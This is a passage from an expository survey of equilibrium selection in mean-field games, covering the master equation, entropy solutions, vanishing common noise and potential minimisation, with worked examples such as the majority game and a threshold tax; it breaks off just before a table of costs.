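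In the infinite population everybody faces the same average cube σ and ends at −σ, so σ = (−σ)³. The only solution is σ = 0, which means nobody moves. With ten players, not moving is also an equilibrium, but there is another in which five players go to 3 and five go to −3. A player at −3 sees four others there and five at 3. The cubes of those nine positions average 27/9 = 3, so −3 is the best place to end. By symmetry, 3 is the best place for the players at 3.

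With 82 players the two groups go to 9 and −9, and with 9,802 players they go to 99 and −99. As N grows, the groups move away from 0 without bound, and the population doesn't approach any distribution. If we replace the cube with an increasing function that becomes infinite at a finite distance, the groups approach that distance from 0 as N grows, and the population approaches a distribution that is not a mean-field equilibrium.

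These equilibria exist because players leave themselves out of the average. In a population of thousands this normally makes almost no difference, but at extreme positions one player's cube is large enough to matter. Lacker's theorem does not cover this example because the theorem requires the cost of effort to grow faster than the gains from position.

Graber's other example uses the earlier game with a tax that applies only if the average final position is below zero. Suppose each player's tax depends on the average of the others. Let T = 1, and let 50 players start at 2 and 51 at −1. This game has counterparts of both mean-field equilibria, in which everybody stays put or everybody moves left by 1. It also has a third equilibrium, in which the 50 players at 2 move to 1 while the 51 at −1 stay. A player who ends at 1 sees 49 others at 1 and 51 at −1, so the others' average is below zero,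 the tax applies and moving was optimal. A player at −1 sees 50 others at each position, so the average is zero, there is no tax and staying was optimal.

As N grows, this third equilibrium approaches a population with half the players at 1 and half at −1. This split cannot be an equilibrium of the infinite game, where all players face the same average and so have the same reason to move. In the finite game, the two halves can choose differently only because a difference of about 2/N in the average turns the whole tax on or off.

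Both of Graber's constructions need an unusual cost. If the population affects costs through a bounded, continuous function, the averages that different players face become the same as N grows, and every N-player equilibrium of this type approaches a mean-field equilibrium, at least along subsequences. Graber suggests discarding finite-game equilibria that don't converge to a mean-field one, which in these examples rules out factions. This rule helps to justify the mean-field model, but it doesn't help select among several mean-field equilibria, and someone trying to explain polarisation might want to keep the factions.

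### What players can see and remember

*An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2019) shows that convergence can fail without badly behaved costs. Players move in a periodic space, subject to individual noise, and each tries to minimise their long-run average cost. Each player has a private cost, which depends on their own position and effort, and a shared cost F, which depends only on the distribution of the other players. Since no player can affect F, everyone in the mean-field game minimises the private cost, and the equilibrium is unique.

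In the N-player game, strategies may depend on all players' past positions. Suppose the lowest possible private cost is 1 and F ranges from 0 to 4, with F = 2 in the mean-field equilibrium, so the total cost there is 3. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that equilibrium costs in the N-player game can approach any value from the planner's optimum, which is below 3, up to but not including 5. Here a cost is an equilibrium cost if, for every ε > 0, there are ε-Nash equilibria with costs arbitrarily close to it.

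The proof adapts the Folk Theorem for repeated games. The players follow an agreed pattern of movement and watch one another. If one departs from it, the rest move to a distribution that makes F almost as large as possible and stay there. The deviator's average cost is then at least nearly 5, so players do better to follow any agreed pattern whose average cost is below 5. A deviation is hard to tell from noise over a short period, but the noise averages out over an unlimited horizon, and the time it takes to catch a deviator doesn't affect the long-run average cost.

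This plan punishes everybody, since all the players share the cost F. Nash equilibrium requires only that no single player can gain by deviating, not that the others would want to carry out the threat. It is hard to believe that thousands of strangers would. The theorem still shows that a unique mean-field equilibrium is not enough to determine how a large finite population behaves if its members have long memories and no deadline.

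With a finite horizon the result is different, because Lacker's closed-loop theorem also covers strategies that use the past positions. The limits thus depend on both the horizon and what players can observe:

| What strategies may depend on | Horizon | Limits of N-player equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| The random noise | Finite | Weak mean-field equilibria |
| Present and past positions, with individual noise | Finite | Weak mean-field equilibria |
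| Present and past positions | Unlimited, average cost | A whole range of costs, even when the mean-field equilibrium is unique |
| Present positions only | Unlimited, average cost | Unknown when Cardaliaguet and Rainer wrote |
| The other players' actions | Finite or unlimited | May lie outside the mean-field equilibria, because players can detect and punish a deviator |

Which case applies depends on the population. Commuters see the traffic but not who caused it, so none of them can be punished for setting out early. A few dozen firms that publish their prices every day are closer to the case in the last row, and a mean-field model may miss some of the outcomes they can sustain.

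### How much is known in 2026

Cecchin and Dianetti wrote in February 2026 that the question of which mean-field equilibria are limits of finite-game equilibria is central to the theory and still largely open. They count only two earlier models with several mean-field equilibria in which researchers had proved that the whole sequence of finite-game equilibria converges and had identified the limit. One is the two-state majority game with closed-loop strategies, and the other is a game on a line with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and open-loop strategies.

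In both cases, the limits minimise the potential, which for the majority game is the function J. This suggests the conjecture that, in all potential games, exact Nash equilibria approach only mean-field equilibria that minimise the potential. The conjecture is not obvious, because the N-player game generally has no potential even when its mean-field limit does.

Cecchin and Dianetti prove that, as N grows, N-player equilibria can only approach mean-field equilibria that minimise the potential. Their result covers a class of linear-quadratic games with a nonlinear dependence on the population's mean, in any number of dimensions. For almost every starting mean, the potential has only one minimiser, and the whole sequence of N-player equilibria converges to it. In one of their examples, the population starts at zero, the potential has two minimisers that are mirror images, and the N-player equilibria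 approach each with probability ½. Staying at zero is also a mean-field equilibrium of that game, but the N-player equilibria never converge to it.

Like the bank-run result, this one rules out a middle equilibrium, though the two proofs are unrelated. The result covers only open-loop strategies. The majority game is the only game on Cecchin and Dianetti's list with both several equilibria and closed-loop strategies, and the proof for it uses the master equation.

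## The master equation when equilibrium is not unique

In their proof for the majority game, Cecchin and colleagues compare the finite game with the master equation, as others had done for monotone games. But the majority game's master equation has no smooth solution when the game has several equilibria, so they first had to decide what counts as a solution.

### How the smooth solution breaks down

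It is easier to count time backward here. Let s be the time left, and let Z(s, m) be the advantage of being in +1 when the population's mean is m. The master equation is then

∂Z/∂s = (Z − m|Z|) · ∂Z/∂m − Z|Z|/2, with Z(0, m) = 2m.

To solve it, take a possible final mean M and follow the equilibrium that ends there backward in time. For positive M, the population's mean and the advantage with s units of time left are

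m = 1 − (1 − M)(1 + Ms)² and z = 2M/(1 + Ms),

and negative M gives the mirror image. As s grows, m traces a curve that carries the value z with it. Such a curve is a characteristic of the equation, and one starts from every M between −1 and 1. If exactly one characteristic reaches the point (s, m), the value it carries is Z(s, m).

Near the even split, M is small, m is about (1 − 2s)M and z is about 2M. The characteristics from both sides therefore converge on m = 0, where the slope of Z is 2/(1 − 2s). This slope is 2 at the end of the game, 4 with 0.25 units of time left and 20 with 0.45 left, and it becomes infinite at s = ½. For larger s the characteristics cross. Three of them meet at s = 2 and m = 0.2, with the values 0.64, −0.12 and −0.62, which are the initial advantages in the three equilibria of the game that starts there. In the minority game the characteristics spread apart, so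 Z stays smooth for any horizon.

No other construction could produce a smooth Z. If a smooth Z existed, then in any equilibrium the gap between z and the value of Z at the population's current mean would be zero at time T. Going backward, the gap changes at a rate of at most a constant times its size, so it would stay zero. Every equilibrium would then follow the equation dm/dt = Z − m|Z|, which has only one solution from each starting mean when Z is smooth, so the game could not have several equilibria from the same starting mean. Graber notes that, for games in which a single number describes the equilibrium, asking whether the equilibrium is unique is the same as asking whether characteristics cross.

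Where they do cross, the value of the game at a point is a set of numbers, such as the three above. Selecting a solution of the master equation requires choosing one number from each set so that the choices fit together.

### Solutions that jump

The majority game's master equation can also be written as

∂Z/∂s + ∂g/∂m = 0, where g(m, Z) = mZ|Z|/2 − Z²/2.

Physicists call an equation of this form a conservation law. The integral of Z over any interval of means changes only through the difference in the flux g between the two ends. This balance does not involve the slope of Z, so it makes sense even if Z jumps inside the interval. A function that satisfies it on every interval is a weak solution.

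By the balance, a jump with Z = Z₋ just to its left and Z = Z₊ just to its right moves at speed (g(Z₋) − g(Z₊))/(Z₋ − Z₊), which is the Rankine-Hugoniot condition. At m = 0 the flux is −Z²/2 and the speed is −(Z₋ + Z₊)/2. A jump at the even split therefore stays there if Z₊ = −Z₋, which also follows from the symmetry of the game.

This condition still allows too many solutions, because as m increases through zero, Z may jump either up from −0.5 to 0.5 or down from 0.5 to −0.5. If Z jumps up, a population just above the even split moves further up, and its path leads to a final mean that accounts for the advantage players expected. If Z jumps down, populations on both sides move towards the even split and reach the jump, and no final mean accounts for the values they started with.

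The Lax condition excludes downward jumps. It requires characteristics to run into a jump from both sides as s grows, so that the terminal condition determines the values on both sides of the jump. At the even split, the Lax condition reduces to Z₊ ≥ 0.

A weak solution whose jumps all meet the Lax condition is an entropy solution, and a single equation like this one has only one entropy solution. This follows from the theory Kružkov developed around 1970, which shows that if Z₁ and Z₂ are entropy solutions, the integral of |Z₁ − Z₂| over all means cannot grow as s increases. Both solutions start from 2m, so the integral starts at zero and stays there. The end points m = 1 and m = −1 need no boundary conditions, because a population's mean can't leave the interval between them. Adding a small diffusion term to the equation and shrinking it to zero also gives the entropy solution, and this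 corresponds to a vanishing common noise in the game.

### The entropy solution of the majority game

Cecchin and colleagues write the solution down explicitly. For m ≠ 0, let M be the one equilibrium final mean that has the same sign as m when s units of time are left. Then Z(s, m) = 2M/(1 + s|M|). For s up to ½ this function is continuous. After that it jumps at m = 0, and these are its values just above the jump:

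| Time left | Final mean from just above an even split | Advantage Z just above an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The advantage falls again for long horizons because a player in the wrong state then has plenty of time to switch cheaply.

This Z determines a single equilibrium from every uneven start. If m₀ is positive, Z is positive too, so the mean rises away from the jump and into the region where Z is smooth. The mean never changes sign. With m₀ = 0.2 and T = 2, the population ends at M ≈ 0.90. The equilibria at −0.07 and −0.83 would require players in +1 to start leaving immediately, which they don't do when Z is positive.

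The rule depends only on whether more or less than half the population starts in +1. At T = 2, if 50.1% start in +1, about 93% end there, and if 49.9% start in +1, about 7% end there.

### What large finite games do

The finite game has only one equilibrium in strategies that react to the current states. In a game with N + 1 players, a player's value depends on the time, their own state and the share μ of the other N players in +1. These values are all known at time T, and the equations for them run backward from T, with a separate equation for every possible μ. Players therefore don't need to forecast a path, as they do in the mean-field game. The equations are ordinary differential equations with bounded solutions, and they have exactly one solution.

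Cecchin and colleagues prove that these values approach the entropy solution as N grows. The result depends on the fact that, in the finite game, a player who agrees with the majority of the others never switches.

When μ is above ½, the advantage of being in +1 at time T is 4μ − 2, and one more companion in +1 is worth 2/N to a player there. Both quantities are positive. Suppose that, going backward from T, one of them first reaches zero at some moment, for some μ above ½. Between that moment and T, only players in the minority move. By the equations, the advantage then shrinks, going backward, at a rate of at most 1 + 2N(1 − μ) times its own size, so it stays positive. The same argument works for the value of a companion, so neither quantity can reach zero.

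If 55 of 101 players start in +1, the number in +1 can therefore never fall below 55. The population doesn't cross the even split, the only place where the entropy solution jumps. The method from the monotone case therefore works on either side of the split, with the entropy solution in place of the smooth one. Cecchin and colleagues conclude that, outside any fixed band around the even split, the players' values differ from the entropy solution by at most C/N, where C depends on the width of the band.

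They also compare each player's path with that of a player who has the same starting state and random shocks but uses the switching rates of the selected equilibrium. The expected largest gap between the two paths is at most C/√N. Since states are either +1 or −1, the gap is 0 or 2, so all but a fraction of about 1/√N of the players follow exactly the path they would under the mean-field equilibrium. As in the monotone case, this error comes mostly from sampling.

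The constants grow without limit as m₀ approaches zero. Some growth is unavoidable, because the players draw their starting states at random and the majority may end up on the other side. With 101 players who each start in +1 with probability 0.6, this happens about 2% of the time, and the population then moves towards −1. If the probability is 0.51, it takes about 10,000 players to make the risk that small.

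For m₀ = 0, Cecchin and colleagues have only simulations, in which the population follows the equilibrium ending near 0.87 or its mirror image, with probability ½ each. In *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games*, Cecchin and Delarue (2020) proved the even odds when a vanishing common noise replaces the growing number of players, but still described the N-player case as open. Symmetry makes the two sides equally likely in the finite game too, but a proof would still have to rule out a population that stays near the even split and leaves it later, as in the weak equilibrium with a coin toss at time 1. The fact that majority players never switch doesn't rule this out.

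The convergence proof needs only a weak solution whose jump the finite population never crosses, and here symmetry keeps the jump at m = 0. The proof does not use the Lax condition or the game's potential. In the biased version of the game, where state +1 has a built-in advantage h, players in a narrow majority for −1 switch to +1 near the end, because the advantage of being in +1 is then close to 2(m + h). To prove convergence for that game, one would have to determine where the jump moves and show that finite populations stay on one side of it.

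Bayraktar and Zhang extended the result to the follow-the-crowd game, in which players benefit at every moment from being in the same state as others, settling a conjecture of Hajek and Livesay. Here the advantage is Z = 0 at the end of the game, and the flux has the extra terms 2ηmZ − m²/2, where η is the rate of background switching. If η is below ½, Z develops a jump at the even split (m = 0) once the time left exceeds the critical horizon T_c. They could not find an explicit formula for Z, so they built it by following each characteristic only until it first returns to m = 0. Exactly one of these shortened curves reaches each point off the jump. From an uneven start, this construction selects the equilibrium in which the majority never changes and rules out all those that swing from side to side.

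For η = 0, majority players again never switch, and the finite games converge to this solution. When η lies between 0 and ½, background jumps can change which state holds the majority in a finite population, so the proof no longer works. Bayraktar and Zhang left that case open. The case matters because a little involuntary switching is more realistic than none.

### Games with more than two states

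With three states, a player compares two advantages instead of one, and two numbers describe the population, so the master equation becomes a system of equations. Kružkov's argument, which compares two solutions through the single number |Z₁ − Z₂|, doesn't carry over to systems. Entropy solutions of systems may not be unique in several space dimensions, and Cecchin and Delarue report that there are very few results about them.

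Restricting attention to potential games avoids the difficulty. Every two-state game is a potential game, but games with three or more states need not be. Let V(t, p) be the lowest value of the potential that can be reached from the distribution p at time t. V satisfies a single equation, for which there is a well-developed theory. The differences between the values of a player's states are slopes of V, so V determines the players' values wherever those slopes exist, which is at almost every starting point.

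V is also semi-concave, and this property replaces the Lax condition. It means that V minus a large enough multiple of |p|² is concave, so along any line the slope of V can jump down but never up. In the majority game with two units of time left, the slope of V with respect to m drops from 0.32 to −0.32 at the even split. Since Z is −2 times this slope, Z jumps up there, as the Lax condition requires. Cecchin and Delarue prove that, if the costs are smooth enough, the master equation of a potential game has exactly one weak solution that is bounded and satisfies a weak form of semi-concavity. That solution is the gradient of V almost everywhere.

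The theorem depends on writing the master equation as a conservation law, which the potential makes possible. Cecchin and Delarue could not define weak solutions for the equation in its original form, so their result has no counterpart for a three-state game without a potential. Their theorem also doesn't describe games with finitely many players. They write that they don't see how the potential would help to prove that the N-player game converges when there are three or more states.

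*Weak solutions to the master equation of potential mean field games* extends the approach to players who move in a periodic space subject to individual noise. The population is then a point in an infinite-dimensional set of distributions, where "almost every starting point" needs a definition. Cecchin and Delarue therefore construct a probability measure on this set, using distributions that are sums of finitely many waves. These suit the problem because individual noise damps each wave at its own rate. They prove that exactly one weak solution satisfies a one-sided bound on its slopes, and that almost every starting distribution has a single path that minimises the potential.

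A different measure could change which starting points count as exceptional. In the majority game with T above ½, the exceptional starting point is the even split, where many modellers would begin.

### When the entropy solution is not an equilibrium

Graber and Mészáros (2022), in *On Some Mean Field Games and Master Equations*, use conservation laws for games that need neither a potential nor individual noise. The players interact only at the final time and only through one number σ, which depends on the final distribution. In the simplest case, players move along a line, moving at speed v costs v²/2 per unit of time, and the final cost at position x is σx. Everybody then moves left at speed σ. If σ = f(average final position) for some rule f, the equilibrium condition is σ = f(m₀ − σT), where m₀ is the average starting position. The function σ(s, m) satisfies

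∂σ/∂s + σ · ∂σ/∂m = 0, with σ(0, m) = f(m),

which is Burgers' equation, the standard textbook example of a conservation law.

The earlier game with a tax fits this description, with σ = 1 if the average final position is below zero and σ = 0 otherwise. The entropy solution has a jump that moves at speed ½. This solution selects the equilibrium with the tax if m₀ is below T/2 and the one without the tax if m₀ is above T/2.

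Graber and Mészáros warn that the entropy solution does not always correspond to an equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that the tax applies only if the average final position is at least zero, and that m₀ lies between 0 and T. If players expect the tax, they move left by T, the average falls below zero and the tax doesn't apply. If they don't expect it, they stay where they are and it applies. So the game has no equilibrium, yet the entropy solution gives σ = m₀/T, as if the government levied a fraction of the tax.

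The entropy solution can also miss an equilibrium that does exist. Suppose the tax applies only if the average is at least 0 and below 1, and let T = 3 and m₀ = 2. If nobody expects the tax, the average stays at 2 and no tax applies. If everybody expects it, the average moves to −1 and no tax applies either, so the only equilibrium is σ = 0. The entropy solution gives σ = ⅔, which would bring the average to 0, where the tax rate is 1, not ⅔.

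In both variants, the entropy solution fills an upward jump in the rule with values that the rule never takes. If f is continuous, every value of σ away from its jumps travels along a characteristic from a final position where f takes that value, so it satisfies the equilibrium condition. A modeller who uses the entropy solution for a tax or subsidy with a threshold has to check it against the equilibrium condition.

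## Selection by vanishing common noise

Vanishing common noise leads to the entropy solution, and this suggests a selection principle that applies to the game directly. The principle is to add a little common noise and keep only the original equilibria that the noisy game's equilibrium approaches as the noise vanishes. It works only if the noisy game has a single equilibrium even though the original game has several.

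### An equation with many solutions

Noise has this effect on some ordinary differential equations. Take a version of an example by Giuseppe Peano:

dx/dt = 2·sign(x)·√|x|, with x(0) = 0.

One solution stays at 0 for ever. Others leave 0 at any time s and follow (t − s)² upward or −(t − s)² downward. Now add a Brownian motion B with a small strength ε:

dx = 2·sign(x)·√|x| dt + ε dB.

For each sequence of shocks, this equation has exactly one solution. By time t the shocks have typically moved x by about ε√t, while the pull away from zero would have moved it by t². These distances are equal at t = ε^(2/3), when x is about ε^(4/3). With ε = 0.001, this happens at t = 0.01, when x is about 0.0001. A path that gets twice that far from zero has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of returning. To stay near zero for a whole unit of time, a path would have to fail to escape in 100 successive periods of length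 0.01.

As ε tends to 0, the solutions that stay at 0 for any length of time therefore disappear, and x follows t² or −t² with probability ½ each. Bafico and Baldi computed such limits for a wide class of equations in one dimension. If the pull to the right is eight times as strong as the pull to the left, for example, the path goes right with probability 0.8.

### A shock that everybody shares

In an infinite population only common noise can play this role, because individual noise averages out. Foguen Tchuendom proved that common noise restores uniqueness in a class of one-dimensional games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and interaction through the population's mean, and gave an example that has several equilibria without common noise.

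The proof relies on the population being described by a single number, the mean, which changes when a shock shifts everybody by the same amount. In most games the whole distribution matters, and a common shift moves it in only one of infinitely many directions. Delarue extended the uniqueness result to many such games, but the common noise then has to be infinite-dimensional.

*Selection of Equilibria in a Linear Quadratic Mean-Field Game* (Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, 2018) studies how the unique equilibrium under common noise behaves as the noise vanishes.

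### A game with three equilibria

Their players move along a line from time 0 to time T. In the simplest case the position X of a player changes by

dX = α dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB, with X(0) = 0,

where α is the speed the player chooses, W is individual noise and B is common noise. A player pays ½(α² + X²) per unit of time and ½(X(T) − c)² at the end. The target c depends on the population's final mean M. It is M/r if M lies between −r and r, 1 if M is larger and −1 if M is smaller. Everybody therefore wants to end on the side where the population ends.

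Let T = 1 and r = 0.316, and suppose at first there is no common noise. A player who expects the target c does best to choose α = −X + c·e^(−(1−t)). The population's mean then ends at only 0.432c, because players are penalized both for speed and for being away from zero. Near M = 0 the best-response map has a slope of 0.432/0.316 ≈ 1.37, so there are three equilibria, with final means of 0.432, 0 and −0.432. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom label them −1, 0 and 1, the negatives of their targets, so the population moves to the right in the equilibrium labelled −1.

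With common noise, nobody knows the final mean in advance, and players act on the target they expect given the shocks so far. Let x be the mean at which the population would end if everybody aimed for zero from now on and no more common shocks came. Let s = ½(1 − e^(−2(1−t))), which falls from 0.432 at the start of the game to 0 at the end. The expected target is a function C(s, x) that satisfies

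∂C/∂s = C·∂C/∂x + ½σ₀²·∂²C/∂x², where C(0, x) is the target for a final mean of x.

This is the viscous Burgers equation, whose diffusion term here comes from the common noise. It has exactly one solution, which is smooth, and the Cole-Hopf transformation gives an explicit formula for it. Each sequence of common shocks therefore leads to one population path.

Without the diffusion term, C becomes steeper at x = 0 as s grows and develops a jump when s reaches 0.316, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Before t = 0.5, the expected target is 1 just to the right of zero and −1 just to the left. The noise turns this jump into a steep slope, and for small σ₀ the solution there is close to

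C = tanh(x/σ₀²).

The expected target rises from near −1 to near 1 across a layer around zero whose width is about σ₀². Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom prove that the population leaves the neighbourhood of zero in a time that shrinks with σ₀. They divide the time into periods of length σ₀², and the path has some chance of leaving in each one. As σ₀ shrinks, the number of periods grows faster than this chance falls. Outside the layer the population therefore moves away from zero at nearly full speed, and the probability that it returns tends to zero. In the limit it follows the equilibrium labelled −1 or the one labelled 1, with probability ½ each, and never the one labelled 0.

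The tanh formula also arises when an observer infers the result of a hidden coin toss. Suppose a fair coin shows 1 or −1, and x moves at that speed plus noise of strength σ₀. Given only x, the expected value of the coin is tanh(x/σ₀²). Players in the noisy game therefore behave as if someone had secretly tossed a coin at time 0 and they were inferring the result from the crowd's movement. The limit is a weak mean-field equilibrium, like the one with a public coin toss in the majority game, but without an actual coin. The limit excludes equilibria with a later coin toss because the population leaves zero almost at once.

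### Starting away from the tie

The start at zero is the least stable, because the jump in C lies there. If the population's initial mean is between −0.316 and 0.316, the game without common noise still has three equilibria. For example, from an initial mean of 0.1 the population can end at 0.47, −0.10 or −0.40. With small common noise, however, x is positive at this start, so the expected target is close to 1 and the population moves right.

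When σ₀ is small, the probability of ending on the other side is about 1/(1 + e^(2x/σ₀²)). It is 12% if x starts at σ₀² and 0.25% if it starts at 3σ₀². The initial mean of 0.1 corresponds to x = 0.037, and with σ₀ = 0.05 the probability is below one in a billion. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom argue similarly that the limit should be a single equilibrium for any nonzero initial mean, though they state their theorem only for an initial mean of zero.

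The odds depend on the ratio of x to σ₀². If the starting point x shrinks with the noise so that x = σ₀², the odds stay at 88% to 12%. A bias that disappears in the limit can still affect the outcome if it is about as large as the layer.

### Why large finite games have the same limit

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom then remove the common noise and consider N players who have only individual noise of strength σ and use open-loop strategies. The population's mean still receives random shocks, because the average of N independent Brownian motions is a Brownian motion of strength 1/√N. The individual shocks therefore act on the mean like common noise with

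σ₀ = σ/√N.

With σ = 1 and 10,000 players, σ₀ is 0.01. The limit as N grows is again the equilibrium labelled −1 or the one labelled 1, with probability ½ each.

The proof has to deal with one difference between the two games, which is that each player's target depends on the average of the other N − 1 players, not of all N. The difference is small, but the expected target rises with a slope of order N inside the layer, and the usual estimates allow an error to grow by a factor of e^(CN) for some constant C. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom instead compare the finite game with solutions of the viscous Burgers equation whose final conditions differ slightly from the true one. The area between two such solutions does not grow, whatever N is, so a small difference in the final conditions stays small. They apply this argument to the first-order conditions of the N-player game, which have exactly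 one solution, but they do not prove that this solution is a Nash equilibrium.

Cecchin and Dianetti found a more direct reason for the agreement. In their potential games with linear motion and quadratic costs, each player responds to the mean position of all N players, including their own. The N-player game then has exactly one open-loop equilibrium when N is large enough. The players' average position in this equilibrium minimises the potential plus a correction of order 1/N, under shocks of strength σ/√N. The mean of the game with common noise solves the same minimisation problem without the correction. As the correction and the shocks vanish, both means can converge only to paths that minimise the potential.

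In one example, all players start around zero in a space of several dimensions where no direction is special, and every direction offers an equally good equilibrium. As the number of players N grows, the population moves off in a direction drawn uniformly at random, and the limit is never the equilibrium in which it stays at zero.

In the game on a line, the layer is so narrow that the starting positions matter more than the later shocks in determining which way the population goes. With 10,000 players and σ = 1, the layer is about 0.0001 wide in x. If the players draw their starting positions independently with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the average start typically differs from zero by 0.01, or 0.004 in x, which is about 40 times the width of the layer.

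### Common noise with finitely many states

Shocks to a population with finitely many states must keep every share between 0 and 1. Cecchin and Delarue use Wright-Fisher noise, named after a model in population genetics. With two states, if a share p of the population is in one of them, the shocks to p have strength ε√(p(1 − p)). This is ε/2 at an even split, about ε/10 when 99% are in one state, and zero when everyone is in the same state. With more states, each pair of states has its own shocks, so the noise can push the population in every direction.

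Near the boundary, where a state is almost empty, the shocks are too weak to restore uniqueness. Cecchin and Delarue therefore add involuntary moves into any state whose share of the population has fallen below a small threshold. The rate of these moves must be at least a constant divided by ε², so it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. The moves are harmless because, without noise, a population that starts with players in every state stays at least some fixed distance from the boundary, and the threshold can shrink below that distance.

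The proof relies on keeping the noisy game a potential game, so that its only equilibrium minimises a noisy version of the potential. The noise alone would destroy this structure, so the proof adds a term to the players' running costs to restore it. This term has no simple formula because it depends on the solution of the minimisation problem itself. As the noise vanishes, any limit of the noisy equilibria provably consists of paths that minimise the original potential. In the majority game with 60% starting in +1 and T = 2, the limit is therefore the equilibrium that ends at 0.90.

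With suitable choices of the threshold and the rate, the average effect of the extra cost along the equilibrium tends to zero. The extra cost could still affect which equilibrium is selected, since a vanishing bias can change the odds in the game on a line. Cecchin and Delarue's theorem shows that one carefully designed disturbance leads to the minimisers of the potential, but they say that they cannot determine the limit without the extra cost.

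### Players with trembling hands

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a related test for games with finitely many strategies. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if players sometimes make mistakes, so that each strategy is played with at least a small probability ε, choosing A is strictly better. Selten keeps only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria of such perturbed games as ε goes to zero, which are now called trembling-hand perfect.

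Graber adapts the idea to mean-field games with infinitely many strategies in which the players interact only through one number σ, such as the rate in the tax game. Each player computes the best speed for the expected σ and intends to follow it, but random shocks perturb the actual movement. These shocks aren't common noise, because they hit each player separately, and they differ from the usual individual noise because players don't optimise over noisy paths.

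Graber has to define the shocks for a population of N points, since it is not clear how to shake a general distribution. The strength of the shocks is ε^N. The bound on the error between the noisy σ and the entropy solution contains a factor that grows exponentially with N, and the shocks have to shrink just as fast to offset it. For players on a line, the bound for large N becomes

ε · S · e^(2Lt) · (1 + R√(2πe)).

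Here S is the largest possible absolute value of σ, t is the length of the game and L measures how much the best speed varies with a player's position. The number σ is zero if the root mean square of the players' final positions is above R. If L = 0 and R = 1, the error is at most about 5.1·ε·S.

Graber's measure of the error combines all possible starting distributions, so it can be close to zero even if the error is large for some of them. For example, the measure is small for a function that equals 1 on distributions within a small distance of "everybody at zero" and 0 elsewhere. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee a small error for a particular population, such as one in which all players start at the same point.

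The trembles are also extremely weak. With ε = 0.5 and 100 players, their strength is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, whereas ordinary individual noise of strength 1 would make the mean fluctuate by 0.1. The result shows that very small mistakes lead to the entropy solution, but not that realistically sized ones do. The selected σ can also be a value that satisfies no equilibrium condition, as in the variants of the tax game. Graber conjectures that the selected σ is an equilibrium from almost every starting arrangement if the best speed always rises with σ and each coordinate of a player's motion depends only on that coordinate.

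### When common noise does not restore uniqueness

Cecchin and Delarue write only that common noise may restore uniqueness if it is rich enough. It can fail to do so if, for example, players move in a plane, common shocks push everybody east or west, and players care only about ending on the same side, north or south, as the majority. The shocks never affect the north-south position, so the several equilibria of the game without noise survive at any noise level.

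A single common shock at time 0 changes where the population starts, but the players then face a game without noise that may have three equilibria. In the game on a line, the common noise has to continue until about t = 0.5, after which the time left is too short for several equilibria.

### Does the limit depend on the kind of noise?

In the Peano equation, the selection probabilities depend on how the strength of the noise varies with x. If the shocks are twice as strong when x is negative as when it is positive, x follows t² with probability 0.72 instead of ½, because the stronger shocks push the path back across zero more often.

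The kind of noise can also change which equilibrium the limit selects from a start that is not a tie. Take the tax game in which the tax applies only if the average final position is below zero, and add common noise whose variance is ε²D(σ), where σ is the tax rate, between 0 and 1, that players currently expect. The expected tax as a function of the time left s and the current average m then satisfies

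∂σ/∂s + σ·∂σ/∂m = ½ε²·D(σ)·∂²σ/∂m².

As ε shrinks, σ approaches a jump from 1 to 0 that moves to the right at a constant speed. Since the equation must hold across the jump, this speed is the integral of σ/D(σ) divided by the integral of 1/D(σ), both from 0 to 1. If D is constant, the speed is ½, as for the entropy solution. If instead D(σ) = 1 + 3σ, so that the shocks are twice as strong when everybody is certain of the tax as when everybody is certain there will be none, the speed falls to about 0.39. With T = 1 and an average starting position of 0.45, the limit is then the equilibrium without the tax, whereas noise of constant strength leads to the equilibrium with it.

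The original game has the same two equilibria in both cases, so it doesn't determine which limit is right. This supports Graber's view that each selection principle is a modelling choice whose advantages and disadvantages depend on the context. Graber also notes that other random perturbations of the same games lead to other selection principles. Anyone using this method to predict whether a tax will apply therefore has to find out what disturbs the population and whether the disturbances grow as the tax becomes more likely.

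The choice is narrower if the model already specifies the players' individual shocks, because the model then determines the strength and form of the average shock and the limit of the finite games.

### Real populations

The best argument for applying the method to real populations is that every finite population has some common noise, because individual shocks average into noise of strength σ/√N. But people's shocks are rarely independent. If 1% of the variance of each player's shocks is shared, the common noise has strength 0.1σ for any number of players, which is larger than σ/√N once there are more than 100. Commuters share the weather and investors share the news, so their common noise does not vanish as the population grows. A model with realistic common noise may have a single equilibrium even if the noise is not taken to zero, and it then predicts odds that depend on the strength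 of the noise.

A more serious objection is that the equilibrium requires very precise information. In the game on a line with 10,000 players and σ = 1, the expected target changes from nearly −1 to nearly 1 when x moves by a few ten-thousandths. To play the equilibrium, every player has to know the population's mean that precisely, although each player's position fluctuates by about 1. They also have to interpret tiny movements of the mean in the same way and know that the others do.

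Players who can estimate the mean only to within 0.01 can't tell which side of the layer they are on. Their actions near the tie then depend on their beliefs about one another's estimates, and economists model these beliefs with private signals.

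## Selection by lowest cost and by lowest potential

Vanishing noise and growing numbers of players both replace the game with a slightly different one. A simpler approach leaves the game unchanged, scores each equilibrium and picks the one with the lowest score. Authors use either the players' cost in the equilibrium or the potential as the score. Both scores give the same choice in the majority game, but they give opposite choices in other games.

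### Cost, planner's optimum and potential

With finitely many players, the interaction between each pair appears twice in the population's total cost but only once in the potential. In the majority game, player i's final cost is −xᵢ times the average state of the other players, so each pair of players i and j adds −xᵢxⱼ/(N − 1) to i's cost and the same amount to j's. If player i changes strategy and nobody reacts, the potential changes by the same amount as i's own cost. Graber (2024), in *Remarks on potential mean field games*, uses this property to define a potential for finite games, following Monderer and Shapley. Because each pair appears only once, the large population's potential contains −M²/2, while the average final cost is −M².

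Both scores also include the cost of switching. In an equilibrium with final mean M, this works out at TM²(1 − |M|) for the average player, which gives

- average player's cost: M²(T − 1 − T|M|)
- potential: M²(T − ½ − T|M|).

Cecchin and colleagues derived the second formula. These are the values for T = 2 when 60% of the players start in +1 (m₀ = 0.2):

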